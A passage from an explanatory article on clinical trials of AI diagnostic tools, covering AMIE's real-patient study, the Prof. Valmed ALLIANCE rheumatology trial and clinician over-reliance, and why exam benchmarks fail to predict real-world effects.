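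The accuracy figures are probably somewhat too high, because the final diagnosis was not independent of AMIE. For 52 of the 98 patients, no test confirmed the diagnosis, so the chart contained only a clinician's judgement. In many cases, that clinician had read AMIE's list before seeing the patient. The physicians who reviewed the charts didn't see AMIE's output, but they couldn't remove its influence on what the clinician had written. AMIE's accuracy tended to be higher for these 52 patients than for the 46 whose diagnosis was confirmed by a test.

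The comparison with the doctors has the same problem. Evaluators who didn't know whether AMIE or a doctor had written each diagnosis and plan found no significant difference in the quality of the diagnoses or in the safety and appropriateness of the plans, but they rated the doctors' plans significantly more practical and cost-effective. The doctors could examine the patient, and many had AMIE's work in front of them, so the evaluation didn't compare AMIE with doctors working alone.

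The tests with actors correctly predicted that AMIE would hold a competent conversation and produce a sensible list of diagnoses. But in the three-visit study, AMIE did better than the doctors on the overall plan at the first visit, and the Boston study found no such advantage. The two studies involved different models and doctors, so the change can't be attributed to real patients alone. A plan for an invented patient also doesn't have to fit a clinic's available appointments. *SymptomAI* would have predicted AMIE's accuracy reasonably well. Its questioning agents listed the right diagnosis in their top five for about 75% of users, and AMIE's figure must be between 75% and 90%.

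AMIE kept a running internal list of diagnoses with probabilities. Its uncertainty fell by similar amounts during the chat whether its final list was right or wrong, so a stopping rule based on confidence would have stopped it just as readily in the cases it got wrong.

It is unknown whether AMIE improved anyone's care, because the study had no comparison group. Clinicians found it helpful in 33 of the 44 visits where they had read the material and answered the survey. In another 16 of the 60 completed surveys, they had not had a chance to read it, partly because staff had to email the transcripts. No benchmark of medical reasoning would have predicted this problem. The patients were also a selected group, because they needed a laptop or desktop computer and had to list English as their main language, and the practice had already screened out emergencies.

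### Certified software and three written cases

Prof. Valmed, a language-model system, has been on sale in Europe as a certified medical product since 2025. MedPage Today's *AI Diagnosing Rheumatic Disease?* (2026) describes ALLIANCE, a randomised trial of the system with 82 doctors from seven hospitals in Germany and Norway. The doctors diagnosed three written cases based on published reports of Cogan syndrome, dermatomyositis and familial Mediterranean fever. No patients were involved. Only about a quarter of the doctors were specialists in rheumatology, the field that covers these diseases. The control group used conventional decision support instead of Prof. Valmed, according to the registry entry reproduced by Syfrah.

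The table adds the doctors' accuracy before they had any help, as given in Yesil Science's *AI did not improve doctors’ diagnostic accuracy* (2026).

| | Prof. Valmed | Other resources |
|---|---|---|
| Correct before help (%) | 22.2 | 23.3 |
| Correct after help (%) | 33.3 | 35.0 |
| Correct diagnosis among up to three (%) | 49.2 | 39.2 |
| Seconds per case | 94 | 206 |

Both groups improved by about the same amount, but the software users took less than half the time. Saving almost two minutes per case without a measurable loss of accuracy is useful, but the trial was too small to show that the groups were equally accurate. Each group gave about 120 answers, so the margin of error on the difference is at least 12 points, and a ten-point gain from the software is still possible.

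Here, a simple test of Prof. Valmed alone would have predicted how doctors performed with it. The software put the correct diagnosis first 33.3% of the time and included it among three suggestions 47.6% of the time. The doctors who used it scored 33.3% and 49.2%. They apparently added almost nothing to the software's answers, and the researchers also found signs of substantial over-reliance. The doctors' average confidence rose from 39% to 57%, well above their accuracy.

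An earlier trial in the same field would have given the wrong forecast. Roemer, Schlicker and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Enhance Diagnostic Reasoning of Medical Students in Rheumatology*, found that students with a language model were significantly more accurate than students with conventional resources, and more accurate than the model alone. They also took longer than the students with conventional resources, at 505 seconds per case instead of 287. Perhaps they spent the extra time checking the model's suggestions, while the doctors in ALLIANCE accepted the suggestions they were given. But the trials used different people and software, and ALLIANCE had only three cases, so a system's score can depend heavily on whether it recognises one rare disease.

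The time saving may not carry over to a clinic either. Clinicians working on a written case have no patient to question or examine, so they spend most of their time looking things up. In the Penda trial, the median consultation lasted 11 minutes with or without AI Consult.

The two trials also call for opposite remedies. At Penda, the advice was mostly sound but officers seldom followed it fully, so better training or more persuasive alerts might help patients. In ALLIANCE, the software was usually wrong and doctors followed it too readily, so making it more persuasive would make matters worse. In the Oxford trial, the models usually had the right answer, but users often came away without it. A hospital that knows only a model's exam score can't tell which of these problems to expect. It could learn a lot by running the model alone on a few hundred of its own cases, then watching what a few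 dozen of its staff do when the model is right and when it is wrong.
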